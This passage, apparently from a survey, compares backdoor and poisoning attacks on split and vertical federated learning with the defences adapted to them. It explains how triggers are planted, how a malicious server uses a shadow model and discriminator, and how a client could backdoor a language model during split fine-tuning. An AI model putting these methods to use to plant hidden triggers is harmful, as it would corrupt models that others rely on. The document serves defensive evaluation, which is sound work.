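The attacks' success rates differ much less when they are tested in the same setting. *ProtoGuard-SL* tested them on CIFAR-10 with four clients, one of them malicious, and 5% of the examples poisoned. Without a defence, VILLAIN succeeded on 92% of triggered inputs, the attack by He and colleagues on 95% and BadVFL on 89%.

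### Why so few poisoned examples can be enough

A backdoor doesn't need many examples if the trigger always appears with the same label. Take a linear top layer, where the gradient for each weight is the output error times the activation. Suppose the trigger adds 1 to an entry of the activation that is normally close to zero. If the server gives a poisoned record a probability $p$ of belonging to the target class, a training step with learning rate $\eta$ raises the weight from that entry to the target class by about

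$$\eta\,(1 - p).$$

All 500 poisoned records push the weight up. The 49,500 clean ones hardly move it, because their value for that entry is close to zero. The weight can therefore grow until the trigger outweighs the record's real features. VILLAIN's pattern covers several entries that vary widely in clean data, so each change looks ordinary. But the combination should be rare enough for the top model to learn.

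The factor $(1 - p)$ also makes backdoors with correct labels harder to plant. If the real features already give the target class a probability of 0.95, the push is only 0.05, compared with 0.5 when the probability is 0.5. In *Label-Free Backdoor Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, Shen et al. (2025) observed that the model learns the original features and tends to ignore the trigger. They counter this by changing which records carry the poison during training. An attacker who can change labels doesn't have this difficulty, because a cat image with the trigger and the label "ship" produces a large error from the start.

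A trigger's design can matter more than the number of poisoned examples. Bai and colleagues tried a simpler trigger that replaced part of the activation with a fixed pattern, using the same label inference as VILLAIN. It succeeded on 23.7% of CIFAR-10 inputs, compared with 98.7% for VILLAIN's trigger, which adds a pattern to the activation and varies it randomly during training.

The attack's success also depends on the attacker's share of the features. On CIFAR-10, VILLAIN's success rate was 98.6% with four clients, 65.6% with eight and 23.6% with sixteen. With more clients, the attacker supplies less of the top model's input and infers labels less accurately. The effect was weaker on MNIST, where the rate was still 87.2% with sixteen clients. Bai and colleagues argue that vertical systems usually connect only a few large companies, so the results for two and four clients are probably the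 most relevant.

Attackers can also work together. Naseri and colleagues split BadVFL's trigger between two of ten clients, but this raised the success rate only from 77.1% to 78.2%. *Cooperative Decentralized Backdoor Attacks* (2025) studies collusion further. It gives sensor networks as an example of a vertical system, because each device observes part of the same scene.

### Fewer labels, or no poison

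Not knowing the labels has become less of an obstacle for attackers. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2023) objected in *A Practical Clean-Label Backdoor Attack with Limited Information in Vertical Federated Learning* that existing attacks needed substantial extra information that attackers may not have. Shen et al.'s attack requires no known labels or target-class examples. It uses the gradients that the server returns to choose which records to poison. Keeping labels on the server therefore doesn't protect it from backdoors if it returns informative gradients.

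*Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026) describes a malicious client that trains honestly while inferring labels, and uses what it has learned to prepare malicious activations. It sends these only when the finished model makes predictions. This is not strictly a poisoning attack, but it matters for defence because a server that checks every activation during training would find nothing wrong. To stop it, the server would also have to check activations at prediction time.

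### What the U-shaped client gains, and what it can lose

A client in U-shaped split learning has its own labels, so it can skip label inference. Shabbir and colleagues describe how a client with both features and labels adds the trigger to some of its images and gives them the wrong label. A client in the sequential form with shared labels can do this too.

Control over the loss gives the U-shaped client another advantage. It can train on

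$$(1-\lambda)\,\ell_{\text{clean}} + \lambda\,\ell_{\text{backdoor}},$$

where the two terms are the losses on clean and triggered examples and $\lambda$ sets the balance. If the server computes the loss, a client can only shift this balance by sending more poisoned examples. A U-shaped client can send the same examples and give the triggered ones more weight, without the server seeing the labels or the loss.

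The backdoor then has to last while the remaining clients train. It works only if the head responds to the trigger, the backbone carries that response forward, and the tail turns it into the target label. The next client starts with the attacker's head and tail but trains both on clean data, and the server's backbone changes too. If any of the three parts stops handling the trigger as before, the backdoor weakens. In *On Feasibility of Server-side Backdoor Attacks on Split Learning*, Tajalli, Ersoy and Picek (2023) call this weakening the "cancellation effect" of training clients in turn and consider it the main challenge for a malicious client.

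Honest clients have no triggered images, so their loss doesn't measure the backdoor's errors, and their training weakens the backdoor only as a side effect of other changes. If each honest turn preserves 80% of the trigger's effect, about 13% is left after nine turns, but an attacker who returns every tenth turn can build it up again. An attacker who has the last turn before training ends loses none of this effect. Backdoors survived in Rieger and colleagues' runs of U-shaped split learning without a defense.

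### Split fine-tuning of language models

The U-shaped form is becoming important for language models because companies may want to fine-tune a large model on private text without owning the hardware to run it. *A Survey on Split Learning for LLM Fine-Tuning* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes systems in which the client keeps a few layers and the server runs the rest.

Language models make it harder to share labels safely. During fine-tuning, the model learns to predict each next token, so the labels are the input text shifted by one position. For "The patient has asthma", the labels are "patient", "has" and "asthma". A client that sent its labels would be sending the text, so Liu and colleagues consider it essential to compute the loss on the client.

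That privacy measure gives a malicious client the same control it has in the image systems. The client could pair a trigger phrase with a continuation of its choice and send the server the resulting activations and gradients. The server would see neither the phrase nor the continuation. Liu and colleagues list both injecting malicious behaviour and reconstructing private text among the threats to these systems.

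Such a client could corrupt only the weights that the server trains, and fine-tuning often updates only a small subset of them to save computation. If the server freezes the backbone and trains a few added modules, poisoned gradients can change only those modules. This limits the attacker but doesn't rule out a backdoor, which may need only a small change. The success rates above come from classifiers with a few possible answers, so they are a poor guide to how well an attacker could control generated text.

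### A server that attacks its clients

A malicious federated server can train a backdoored model on its own data and send it to every client. A split learning server can't do this, because it doesn't hold the bottom model.

If a backdoor depends on a white square in the image, the client's bottom model has to pass on enough information about the square for the top model to recognise it. The server can encourage this only through the gradients it returns.

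Tajalli and colleagues tried this in the sequential form with shared labels, and mostly failed. In one attack, the server created a surrogate client with its own bottom model and poisoned data. It combined the honest client's loss with the surrogate's:

$$\ell = \alpha\,\ell_{\text{honest}} + (1-\alpha)\,\ell_{\text{surrogate}}.$$

A weakness of the attack under this formula is that the poisoned data can change the top model but never directly train the honest bottom model to encode the trigger. The surrogate's loss doesn't depend on the honest client's activations, so with ordinary backpropagation its gradient with respect to them is zero, and the honest client receives only $\alpha$ times its usual gradient. The surrogate also starts from different random weights, so the top model may learn to recognise a trigger in a form that the honest client doesn't produce.

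With LeNet, a small image network, the attack succeeded on over 90% of triggered MNIST images in some settings, but it failed completely at the deepest of three cuts. With a nine-layer ResNet, the success rate on MNIST was almost always close to zero. Tajalli and colleagues also tried placing a trained network between client and server to turn clean activations into backdoored ones. They concluded that neither method worked reliably, even though they had given the attacker advantages including a large trigger, knowledge of the client's architecture and as much data as a client.

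Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Chronic Poisoning*, had much more success because they gave the client's bottom model a direct reason to change. Their attack has three stages:

1. While normal training goes on, the server trains a "shadow" bottom model on a small dataset of its own that includes triggered images.
2. The server fine-tunes the shadow model and its top model together until they respond to the trigger.
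3. The server trains a discriminator, a network that tries to tell the client's activations from the shadow model's. It returns gradients that push the client to make its activations indistinguishable, as well as gradients for the real task.

The client's bottom model learns to imitate the shadow model, including its response to the trigger, without processing a triggered image. The table gives the results for a ResNet-18 cut after its first residual block, with ten clients.

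| Dataset | Server's own examples | Attack success rate | Accuracy without attack | Accuracy with attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 500 | 92.8% | 99.1% | 94.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 1,250 | 97.4% | 92.6% | 87.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,500 | 91.8% | 93.9% | 88.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 2,500 | 91.2% | 56.1% | 51.4% |

Accuracy on the main task drops by about 5 points on every dataset, an effect Yu and colleagues describe as limited. On MNIST, however, this means the error rate rises more than sixfold, from 0.9% to 5.7%. A client that knew what accuracy to expect might become suspicious, but it would have to test the finished model to see the drop.

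The gradients are a better explanation for why the two studies disagree than the attacker's knowledge. Yu and colleagues' discriminator pulls the client's activations towards a backdoored target, while Tajalli and colleagues' surrogate client does not. The attacker's knowledge can't explain the disagreement, since Tajalli and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew more. The studies also used different networks and triggers, so they can't be compared directly.

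The depth of the cut may also matter. Yu and colleagues tested cuts immediately before and after the first residual block, both very early in the network. The attack was slightly more successful at the later cut on all four datasets, though by less than 2 points on some, and they attribute the gain to the client's extra capacity to encode the trigger. Tajalli and colleagues, however, mostly found less success at deeper cuts. *Chronic Poisoning* shows that a server can implant a backdoor through gradients when the client holds only a few layers, but it doesn't establish what happens when the client holds half the network.

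Withholding labels from the server doesn't necessarily prevent it from planting a backdoor. *A Stealthy Backdoor Attack for Without-Label-Sharing Split Learning* (2024) proposes a server-side attack for systems where clients keep their labels, and considers servers both with and without knowledge of the client's architecture.

### How a client can test the server

A client can't inspect the top model, but it can check whether the gradients make sense. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek proposed SplitGuard for this in 2022. As Yu and colleagues describe it, the client occasionally submits some deliberately erroneous data and watches how the returned gradients change.

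This can work because wrong labels change the gradients that an honest server returns. If the server gives the correct one of two classes a probability of 0.9, flipping the label reverses the sign of the output error and makes it nine times as large. The gradient that the client receives for its activations should change similarly. A server that ignores the labels and trains for a different objective would return much the same gradient with either label.

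SplitGuard was designed to detect servers that hijack training to reconstruct private data, and whose gradients are unrelated to the real task. *Chronic Poisoning* is a harder case because its third stage keeps the real task's loss, so part of its gradient would still respond to a wrong label. Yu and colleagues intended the attack to look like honest training, but they didn't test it against SplitGuard.

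Such checks can also conflict with the server's defences. A client that tests the server by submitting wrong labels looks like a label-flipping attacker to an honest server. A system that uses both kinds of check would need to keep the tests rare enough that the server doesn't exclude honest clients, but frequent enough to catch a server that attacks only late in training.

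## Experiments that move federated defences into split training

Defences built for federated learning usually weaken attacks on split training but rarely stop them. Rieger and colleagues tested several in the U-shaped form, Dou and colleagues in the vertical form, and Xie and Lyu in SplitFed. Each group was proposing its own defence and used the federated ones for comparison.

| | U-shaped | Vertical | SplitFed |
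|---|---|---|---|
| Tested by | Rieger and colleagues | Dou and colleagues | Xie and Lyu |
| Clients | 10, of which 2 malicious | 4, of which 1 malicious; also 8, of which 3 malicious | 10, of which 2 malicious |
| Attack | Backdoor triggered by cars in front of stripes | Five backdoor attacks, including VILLAIN | Poisoned inputs, labels, activations or weights |
| Federated rules tested | Krum, FreqFed, clipping with noise | Trimmed mean, Multi-Krum | Trimmed mean, median, Krum and six others |
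| What the rules compared | Changes to the backbone after each client's turn | Activations of different training examples | Contributions of different clients |

### Comparing clients in a queue

In the U-shaped test, the server compared the changes that successive clients had caused in its backbone. Rieger and colleagues gave Krum the Euclidean distances between these changes. FreqFed, a federated defence that breaks each update into frequency components and clusters the low ones, needed more adaptation, so they added the rollback from their own defence, SafeSplit. They applied clipping and noise without changes.

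None of the three defences removed the backdoor, and clipping with noise also reduced accuracy on clean images. The test used an IID rate of 0.6, at which a client's main class makes up 46% of its data, compared with 28% at the default rate. Honest clients therefore differed more than usual, which made the test hard for any defence that looks for outliers. However, the attack was also weaker, succeeding on 44.7% of triggered inputs without a defence instead of the usual 59.3%.

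Krum has another problem in a queue, even when it correctly identifies an honest client. Updates in a federated round are all equally recent, but the lowest score in a queue may belong to a client that trained eight turns ago. Restoring that client's backbone would discard the honest training since then. Rieger and colleagues point out that split learning needs the latest acceptable model rather than the one with the best score.

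### Comparing training examples instead of clients

Vertical clients hold different features, so Dou and colleagues mostly compared records rather than clients. Multi-Krum kept the records whose combined activations lay closest to those of their neighbours, and HDBSCAN, a clustering method, searched for dense groups. The trimmed mean removed the largest and smallest values in each dimension. These rules use the same arithmetic as in federated learning, but they no longer identify malicious clients; Multi-Krum, for example, rejects suspicious records.

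Of the remaining defences, which make no comparisons, one adds random noise to the combined activations during training. Two others prune the finished top model by setting some of its weights to zero, one choosing the largest weights and the other choosing those most sensitive to small changes.

Dou and colleagues also tested these defences in U-shaped split learning against Rieger and colleagues' backdoor attack, with ten clients, two of them malicious. The server filtered the activations passing from the head to the backbone. The table gives the attack success rate on CIFAR-10, with accuracy on clean images in brackets, both in per cent. The two columns for vertical split learning show results against the VILLAIN attack.

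| Defence | Vertical, 1 of 4 malicious | Vertical, 3 of 8 malicious | U-shaped, 2 of 10 malicious |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76 (84) | 97 (78) | 94 (67) |
| Trimmed mean | 57 (83) | 86 (82) | 66 (59) |
| Multi-Krum | 48 (77) | 82 (72) | 58 (57) |
| Clustering | 55 (82) | 94 (80) | 39 (64) |
| Noise | 57 (83) | 89 (78) | 57 (62) |
| Pruning the largest weights | 67 (80) | 85 (79) | 38 (64) |
| Pruning sensitive weights | 48 (82) | 88 (72) | 44 (59) |

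With one malicious client in the vertical form, the trimmed mean cut VILLAIN's success rate by a quarter and Multi-Krum cut it by 37%. With three, the reductions were only 11% and 15%. The second test had more clients as well as a larger malicious share, so it doesn't isolate the effect of either. But VILLAIN's success rate in that test stayed above 80% under both rules, so neither would be much use against attackers who work together.

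Multi-Krum also lowered accuracy by 7 points with one malicious client. It did even worse against an attack that Dou and colleagues built on Fu and colleagues' label inference, reducing accuracy from 82% to 67% and the attack's success rate only from 72% to 65%. Nobody tested why, but it is probably because honest examples of unusual-looking objects have few close neighbours, so Multi-Krum would discard them, while a small group of records with the same trigger could be similar enough to one another to be kept.

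On CIFAR-10, when one client in four was malicious, the most effective of the six adapted defences was pruning sensitive weights, which does not compare clients or records. All four previously published attacks had their lowest or joint lowest success rates against it. Pruning reduced accuracy by 2 to 6 points, and the attacks still succeeded 30% to 57% of the time. When three of eight clients were malicious, they succeeded 73% to 92% of the time.

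These results come from fairly mild attacks that poisoned 1% of the examples. With 3% poisoned, the backdoor succeeded on more than 95% of triggered inputs despite pruning of the largest weights. Doubling the strength of the trigger in He and colleagues' attack brought the success rate close to 85% despite the added noise.

In the U-shaped form, the ranking of the defences depended on the dataset. With clustering, the attack's success rate was 39% on CIFAR-10 and 70% on CINIC-10, a larger set of similar images. With Multi-Krum, the rates were 58% and 29%. The U-shaped form may also undermine the filters' main assumption, that most examples are clean. In Rieger and colleagues' default attack, 75% of a malicious client's examples are poisoned. If Dou and colleagues kept that share, a filter that examined one client's batch at a time would receive mostly poisoned examples from a malicious client.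 A filter on activations also misses any poisoned gradients.

### Partial transfer in SplitFed

Some federated defences also work in SplitFed. When Xie and Lyu poisoned the inputs of two clients in ten, plain averaging left the MNIST model at 10.12% accuracy, about the level of guessing, and the trimmed mean left it at 11.12%. Krum kept accuracy at 76.77%, DnC at 80.58% and ShieldFL at 83.73%. DnC takes a random sample of the weights, finds the direction in which the clients' updates vary most, and discards the clients that lie farthest along it. ShieldFL compares the directions of the updates to find malicious ones, and can do so while the updates are encrypted.

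SplitFed clients start each round from the same bottom model, which probably explains why comparing them still works. However, Xie and Lyu give few details of how they divided each rule between the two servers, so it is hard to tell which half of the model each rule protected.

The results were also unstable. In *TOFD*, Xie and Lyu worked with Huang to repeat most of the comparison, this time with 100 clients, 20% of them malicious as before. The table gives accuracy in both studies when the clients' data were evenly distributed. Bulyan, one of the defences in the table, uses Krum to select a group of updates and then, for each weight, averages the values closest to the median.

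| Defence | Inputs, 10 clients | Inputs, 100 clients | Weights, 10 clients | Weights, 100 clients | Activations, 10 clients | Activations, 100 clients |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 10.12 | 10.73 | 44.74 | 18.56 | 96.90 | 91.87 |
| Trimmed mean | 11.12 | 10.28 | 64.82 | 38.31 | 94.88 | 92.59 |
| Median | 46.42 | 88.85 | 62.90 | 89.34 | 68.57 | 75.13 |
| Krum | 76.77 | 91.96 | 15.91 | 91.83 | 71.62 | 77.91 |
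| Bulyan | 10.64 | 10.33 | 21.90 | 18.89 | 96.82 | 91.71 |
| FLTrust | 76.48 | 11.01 | 48.70 | 71.59 | 94.42 | 30.09 |
| DnC | 80.58 | 11.48 | 82.18 | 91.04 | 95.33 | 79.04 |
| ShieldFL | 83.73 | 11.29 | 84.24 | 92.93 | 96.35 | 69.10 |

ShieldFL was the best federated defence against poisoned inputs in the first study, but in the second it produced a model no better than guessing. The median and Krum improved, reaching 89% and 92% accuracy. Krum's accuracy under poisoned weights rose from 16% to 92%.

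The number of clients may account for part of this. In the first study, Xie and Lyu found that DnC got much worse as they added clients. But the second study also used larger batches and trained for 300 epochs instead of 100, so the cause remains uncertain. Krum's results were steadier against false labels, with accuracy of 83% in the first study and 90% in the second, compared with 79% and 60% for plain averaging.

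The trimmed mean may have failed because of its settings. A trimmed mean that drops as many values as it can from both ends becomes the median, so a large gap between the two suggests that the trimmed mean dropped too few. With 100 clients and poisoned inputs, the gap was 79 points. For the first study, Xie and Lyu list a parameter of 10 for the trimmed mean and Krum. If this is a percentage, like the malicious share listed beside it, the trimmed mean dropped one client's value at each end, too few for its guarantee to hold against two attackers.

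Bulyan's guarantee didn't apply in the first study either. It requires at least $4f + 3$ clients when $f$ are malicious, so two attackers require 11 clients, and the study had ten. This shortfall can't fully explain Bulyan's poor results, because Bulyan did just as badly with 100 clients, when the guarantee required only 83.

### When a defence makes things worse

In Xie and Lyu's first study, poisoned activations did no measurable damage under plain averaging, but accuracy fell to 68.57% with the median, 71.62% with Krum and 20.06% with SparseFed, which limits each round's changes to a small part of the model. All three defences kept accuracy above 93% when nobody attacked, so the losses came from the combination of defence and attack. The median and Krum also did worse than plain averaging in the second study.

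Neither study explains why. One possibility is that mild poisoning shifts a median more than a mean. Suppose three honest clients want to change a weight by 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9, and poisoned activations leave two malicious clients with updates of 0. The honest average is 0.4. The mean of all five updates is 0.24, or 60% of the honest average, while the median is 0.1, or 25%. Krum has a different weakness, because a merely useless update can lie in the middle of the group, and Krum may then select it as the only update for that round.

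Adding a second attack sometimes reduced the damage. In the first study, Krum's accuracy was 15.91% when only the weights were poisoned, but 76.20% when the activations were poisoned too. Bulyan's accuracy rose from 21.90% to 73.00%, and plain averaging's from 44.74% to 68.22%. The rise for plain averaging might be partly chance, because its results under poisoned weights had a reported spread of almost 20 points. Krum's spread was under 5 points, far too small to explain a gain of about 60 points.

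The poisoned activations may have changed the gradients that malicious clients received, pushing their bottom models farther from the honest ones and making them easier for Krum to reject. This can't explain the result for plain averaging, which doesn't reject any clients. There, the two corruptions may have partly cancelled each other out, or the attackers may have spread a limited amount of change over two targets. These explanations are guesses. With 100 clients, the reversal disappeared for Krum, which fell from 91.83% to 84.29% when the attackers added poisoned activations.

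Other defences showed the opposite pattern. FLTrust kept accuracy at 48.70% under poisoned weights and 94.42% under poisoned activations, but only 11.33% under both.

### The same defences in federated learning

A weak result in split training shows a failure to transfer only if the defence works well in federated learning, and often it doesn't. In *SoK*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested 17 defences against 15 attacks in ordinary federated learning, on even and uneven data. They weren't proposing a defence of their own, which makes this the most neutral comparison available. The table gives averages in per cent over all their settings. The targeted attacks in the last column are mostly backdoors.

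| Defence | Accuracy under model poisoning, MNIST | Accuracy under model poisoning, CIFAR-10 | Success of targeted attacks, MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 62.4 | 57.2 | 76.7 |
| Trimmed mean | 59.1 | 61.8 | 69.2 |
| Median | 72.5 | 68.8 | 42.4 |
| Krum | 58.4 | 60.2 | 29.1 |
| Multi-Krum | 57.2 | 64.6 | 32.5 |
| Bulyan | 56.4 | 63.0 | 27.8 |
| DnC | 83.3 | 69.8 | 53.2 |
| FLTrust | 92.0 | 72.0 | 18.8 |

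On MNIST, the trimmed mean, Krum, Multi-Krum and Bulyan all did worse than plain averaging against model poisoning, so a defence can do harm even when the model is not split. The trimmed mean also did little against targeted attacks in federated learning, so its weak results against VILLAIN are unsurprising. Multi-Krum is a better candidate for a defence that lost effectiveness in the move to split training. It more than halved the success of targeted attacks in the federated tests, but on MNIST in the vertical form it reduced VILLAIN's success only from 92% to 59%. The attacks differ, so this comparison is rough.

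FLTrust seems to lose the most in the move to SplitFed. It had the best averages in all three columns for federated learning, but in SplitFed its accuracy under a single attack ranged from 11% to 94%. This is consistent with FLTrust needing a server that can train the whole model.

Uneven data weakens these defences even when the model is not split. In MNIST tests where each client sent one gradient per round, switching from even to uneven data reduced average accuracy under model poisoning from 91.9% to 52.3% with the median and from 95.1% to 66.1% with DnC. With FLTrust, accuracy fell much less, from 95.4% to 88.3%.

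Attacks designed to evade detection benefit most from uneven data. The MinMax attack keeps each malicious update no farther from any honest update than the honest updates are from each other. In the same MNIST tests, MinMax reduced average accuracy across the defences from 96.9% to 87.2% on even data and from 93.7% to 27.6% on uneven data.

*Compression Footprints as Security Signals for Model-Poisoning Defense in Federated Learning* (2026) also reports that the median, trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan each do well in some settings and fail in others. DnC was more dependable, but the server has to supply the number of malicious clients or a reliable upper bound on it. *Bypassing Krum* (2026) presents an adaptive attack that positions malicious updates so that Krum selects them.

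Defences can also fail when there are few clients. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) reports that the trimmed mean and the median did no better than plain averaging in tests with four clients, two of them coordinated attackers. With that many attackers, both methods can still include an attacker's value. If the honest clients send 1 and 1.1 and both attackers send −10, dropping the highest and lowest values leaves −10 and 1, which average −4.5. The median of the four values is also −4.5.

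Krum withstood the attack in that study, but it has no guarantee when half the clients are malicious. With four clients and one expected attacker, Krum scores each update by its distance to the nearest other update. If two attackers sent identical updates, both updates would score zero, and Krum would select one of them. Split systems that connect a few companies may have just as few clients.

### Who adapted the baselines

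Researchers proposing a rival defence adapted every federated defence in these tests, which is the main weakness of the evidence from split training. They chose what each defence compared, where it ran and how to set its parameters. Rieger and colleagues tried to be fair by giving FreqFed part of their own method. But they had less reason to tune Krum than SafeSplit, and the other groups also had less reason to tune the federated defences than their own.

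Defences designed for split training also look worse when competitors test them. SafeSplit reduced the attack success rate to 0.3% or less in Rieger and colleagues' main CIFAR-10 tests, but only to 32% in Dou and colleagues' test. HealSplit kept 93.88% accuracy under combined label and activation poisoning in its first study but 49.53% in *TOFD*, although Xie and Lyu worked on both. Different attacks and settings may explain these gaps without any unfair testing. Because a defence's results can vary this much between studies, a poor result for an adapted version of Krum is weak evidence that Krum can't work in split training.

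The adapted defences may also seem stronger than they are, because many of the attacks were simple. Wan and colleagues' MISA attack left accuracy on CIFAR-10 low under the median, trimmed mean and Krum. That result is a better guide to how these defences would perform against a determined attacker than Krum's 92% on MNIST is.

The final table collects the measured results of moving federated defences into split training. For the U-shaped and vertical forms, it lists Dou and colleagues' results for the backdoor's success rate on CIFAR-10, without and with the defence. The drop in accuracy is measured against the undefended model under the same attack. For SplitFed, the table lists accuracy drops on MNIST in percentage points, first with 10 clients and then with 100.

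| Defence | Form | Transfer | Remaining harm and cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | U-shaped | Partial | Success 94% to 66%; accuracy cost 8 points |
| Trimmed mean | Vertical | Weak | Success 76% to 57% with 1 of 4 malicious, 97% to 86% with 3 of 8 |
| Trimmed mean | SplitFed | None against poisoned inputs, possibly because of its settings | Inputs: drops of 86 and 86 |
| Multi-Krum | U-shaped | Partial | Success 94% to 58%; accuracy cost 10 points |
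| Multi-Krum | Vertical | Partial with one attacker, weak with three | Success 76% to 48%, then 97% to 82%; accuracy cost 7 and 6 points |
| Krum | SplitFed | Good with 100 clients, except against activations | Inputs: 20 and 2; weights: 81 and 2; activations: 25 and 16 |
| Median | SplitFed | Good with 100 clients, except against activations | Inputs: 47 and 3; weights: 31 and 3; activations: 25 and 17 |
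| DnC | SplitFed | Good against weights, unreliable against inputs | Weights: 15 and 4; inputs: 17 and 83 |
| ShieldFL | SplitFed | Good against weights, unreliable against inputs | Weights: 13 and 2; inputs: 14 and 84 |
| FLTrust | SplitFed | Unreliable | Inputs: 20 and 85; activations: 2 and 66 |
| Clustering | U-shaped | Partial, varies by dataset | Success 94% to 39%; accuracy cost 3 points |
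| Clustering | Vertical | Weak | Success 76% to 55%, then 97% to 94% |
| Noise | U-shaped | Partial | Success 94% to 57%; accuracy cost 5 points |
| Noise | Vertical | Weak | Success 76% to 57%, then 97% to 89% |
| Pruning sensitive weights | U-shaped | Partial | Success 94% to 44%; accuracy cost 8 points |
| Pruning sensitive weights | Vertical | Partial with one attacker, weak with three | Success 76% to 48%, then 97% to 88%; accuracy cost 2 and 6 points |

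## Detecting poisoning from changes in the server's weights

The server in U-shaped split learning has no access to its clients' data, labels or layers, but it can measure how each client's turn changes the backbone. SafeSplit (Rieger et al., NDSS 2025) checks these changes much as a federated server checks client updates, and can undo a bad one before the next client trains.

In the earlier queue example, honest clients move a weight halfway towards 1. An attacker dragged the weight from 0.75 to −4, which made the next honest client's update of 2.5 look suspicious. If the server restores 0.75 first, that client's update is only 0.125. Rolling back removes the attack and keeps later honest updates similar enough to compare.

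### One check, step by step

Suppose $N$ clients train in a fixed order. The server keeps the last $N$ backbones, one from each client. After turn $t$ it does the following:

1. It stores the new backbone $B_t$ and drops the oldest.
2. For each stored backbone, it computes the change $B_i - B_{i-1}$, breaks this into frequency components and keeps the low ones.
3. It gives each backbone a frequency score, the sum of the distances from its components to those of the $N/2+1$ closest backbones.
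4. It gives each backbone a rotational score, which measures how unusually the directions of its weights changed.
5. It lists the $N/2+1$ backbones with the lowest frequency scores and the $N/2+1$ with the lowest rotational scores.
6. It picks the most recent backbone that is on both lists, and the next client trains from there.

If the newest backbone is on both lists, training continues. Otherwise the server rolls back to an earlier backbone and tells the next client which head and tail belong to it. Clients pass signed copies of the heads and tails along the queue, so the server never receives them. A client whose work the server skips still gets its turn in the next round.

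The frequency components come from the discrete cosine transform, which describes a table of numbers as a sum of wave patterns. A row of changes $(1, 1, 1, 1)$ appears only at the lowest frequency, while $(1, -1, 1, -1)$ appears mostly at the highest. Rieger and colleagues reason that a backdoor conflicts with what the model has learned from earlier clients, so implanting it requires a large change in the model's behaviour, and that such changes show up in the low frequencies.

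The theory behind this is weak. The research they cite, including *On the Spectral Bias of Neural Networks* (2019), concerns the frequencies of the function that a network learns, not patterns in its table of weights. The order of the neurons in that table is also arbitrary, and swapping two neurons together with their connections changes the table's frequencies but not the network's predictions. All the backbones in one training run share the same order, so they can still be compared consistently, but the case for using the low frequencies rests on experiments.

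With its usual scaling, the transform also preserves distances, so if the server kept every frequency, the score would be a sum of ordinary distances between updates, which is close to what Krum uses. Krum failed to stop the backdoor in the same study, so SafeSplit's advantage must come from dropping the high frequencies, from the rotational score, or from restoring the latest acceptable backbone instead of the one with the best score. Rieger and colleagues plot both scores over time but don't report the attack success rate with either score alone.

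The printed formula also gives the wrong change after a rollback, because $B_{i-1}$ is then the rejected backbone, not the one from which client $i$ started. In the queue example, the fourth client would move the restored weight from 0.75 to 0.875, a change of 0.125, but the formula would give $0.875 - (-4) = 4.875$. An implementation should subtract the backbone that the client received.

### Ten clients, six places

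With $N = 10$, each list contains six of the ten backbones. The two lists must therefore share at least two, so the server always has a backbone to restore. The table shows an invented example in which turns 5 and 10 are malicious. Rank 1 is the lowest score.

| Turn | Client | Frequency rank | Rotational rank | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (newest) | Attacker | 10 | 5 | No |
| 9 | Honest | 4 | 8 | No |
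| 8 | Honest | 2 | 3 | Yes |
| 7 | Honest | 7 | 1 | No |
| 6 | Honest | 1 | 6 | Yes |
| 5 | Attacker | 9 | 10 | No |
| 4 | Honest | 3 | 7 | No |
| 3 | Honest | 8 | 2 | No |
| 2 | Honest | 5 | 4 | Yes |
| 1 | Honest | 6 | 9 | No |

The attacker at turn 10 passes on the rotation score but fails on the frequency score, which is why the defense uses both. The server restores the backbone from turn 8 and loses the honest training from turn 9. In the worst case, it would have to go back eight turns.

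Each score also rejects four of the ten backbones when there is no attack. If each score is as likely to reject the newest backbone as any other, the server will discard it 40% of the time when the two scores agree perfectly and 64% of the time when they are unrelated. Rieger and colleagues describe the exclusion of honest clients as occasional. The newest backbone could be rejected only occasionally if honest updates shrink as training goes on, because the older, larger updates would then account for most of the rejections. They don't report how many turns the server discarded.

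Rieger and colleagues report that, without an attack, CIFAR-10 accuracy after 50 rounds was 69.3% with no defence and 66.6% with SafeSplit. They do not consider the drop significant, but 2.7 points is a real loss for an operator who may never face an attacker. It is also a small loss if the server discarded close to 40% of the 500 turns. Either the server accepted honest clients more often than chance would suggest, or much of the discarded training was redundant.

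SafeSplit thus doesn't quite meet its designers' requirement that a defence be able to accept every client when there is no attack. It avoids the endless retraining they were worried about because it always moves on to the next client instead of repeating a turn.

### What the rotational score measures

The published descriptions of the rotational score disagree. The conference paper by Rieger and colleagues uses the angle between successive backbones:

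$$\theta(t) = \arccos\left(\frac{B_t \cdot B_{t-1}}{\lVert B_t\rVert\,\lVert B_{t-1}\rVert}\right).$$

The later full version by Rieger and colleagues calls the arccosine an accident and replaces the formula with $\theta(t) = \arctan(B_t)$. Taken literally, the new formula gives the arctangent of every weight, not an angle between two backbones or two updates. It also depends on scale, since doubling a weight from 1 to 2 raises its arctangent from 45° to about 63°, but the paper describes the measure as robust to scaling.

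An appendix to the full version resolves part of the conflict, and the conference slides by Rieger and colleagues show the same steps. The server arranges the weights in a matrix $W$ and computes the mean $r_i$ of each row and $c_j$ of each column. It then turns every weight into a point with the coordinates

$$x_{ij} = r_i W_{ij}, \qquad y_{ij} = c_j W_{ij},$$

and takes the angle of that point from the horizontal axis. Finally, it subtracts the angle in the previous backbone, divides by $2\pi$, and compares the result with those of the other stored backbones.

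Doubling every weight in the backbone quadruples both coordinates but leaves the angles unchanged, so in this sense the measure ignores scale. The size of an update still affects how much an angle changes. For example, in a matrix with rows $(1, 2)$ and $(3, 4)$, the first weight has a row mean of 1.5 and a column mean of 2, which gives an angle of 53.1°. If training raises that weight by 1, the angle falls by 1.8°, and if training raises it by 2, the angle falls by 2.9°.

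The weight $W_{ij}$ appears in both coordinates and cancels out of their ratio, $c_j / r_i$, so it affects its own angle only through the two means and its sign. If a weight goes from 0.001 to −0.001, its point moves to the opposite side of the origin and the angle jumps by 180°. Honest training also changes the signs of small weights, so it is hard to see why the measure should be resilient to small random perturbations, as Rieger and colleagues say it is. It might still separate attackers from honest clients over millions of weights, but that would have to be shown empirically because it doesn't follow from the geometry.

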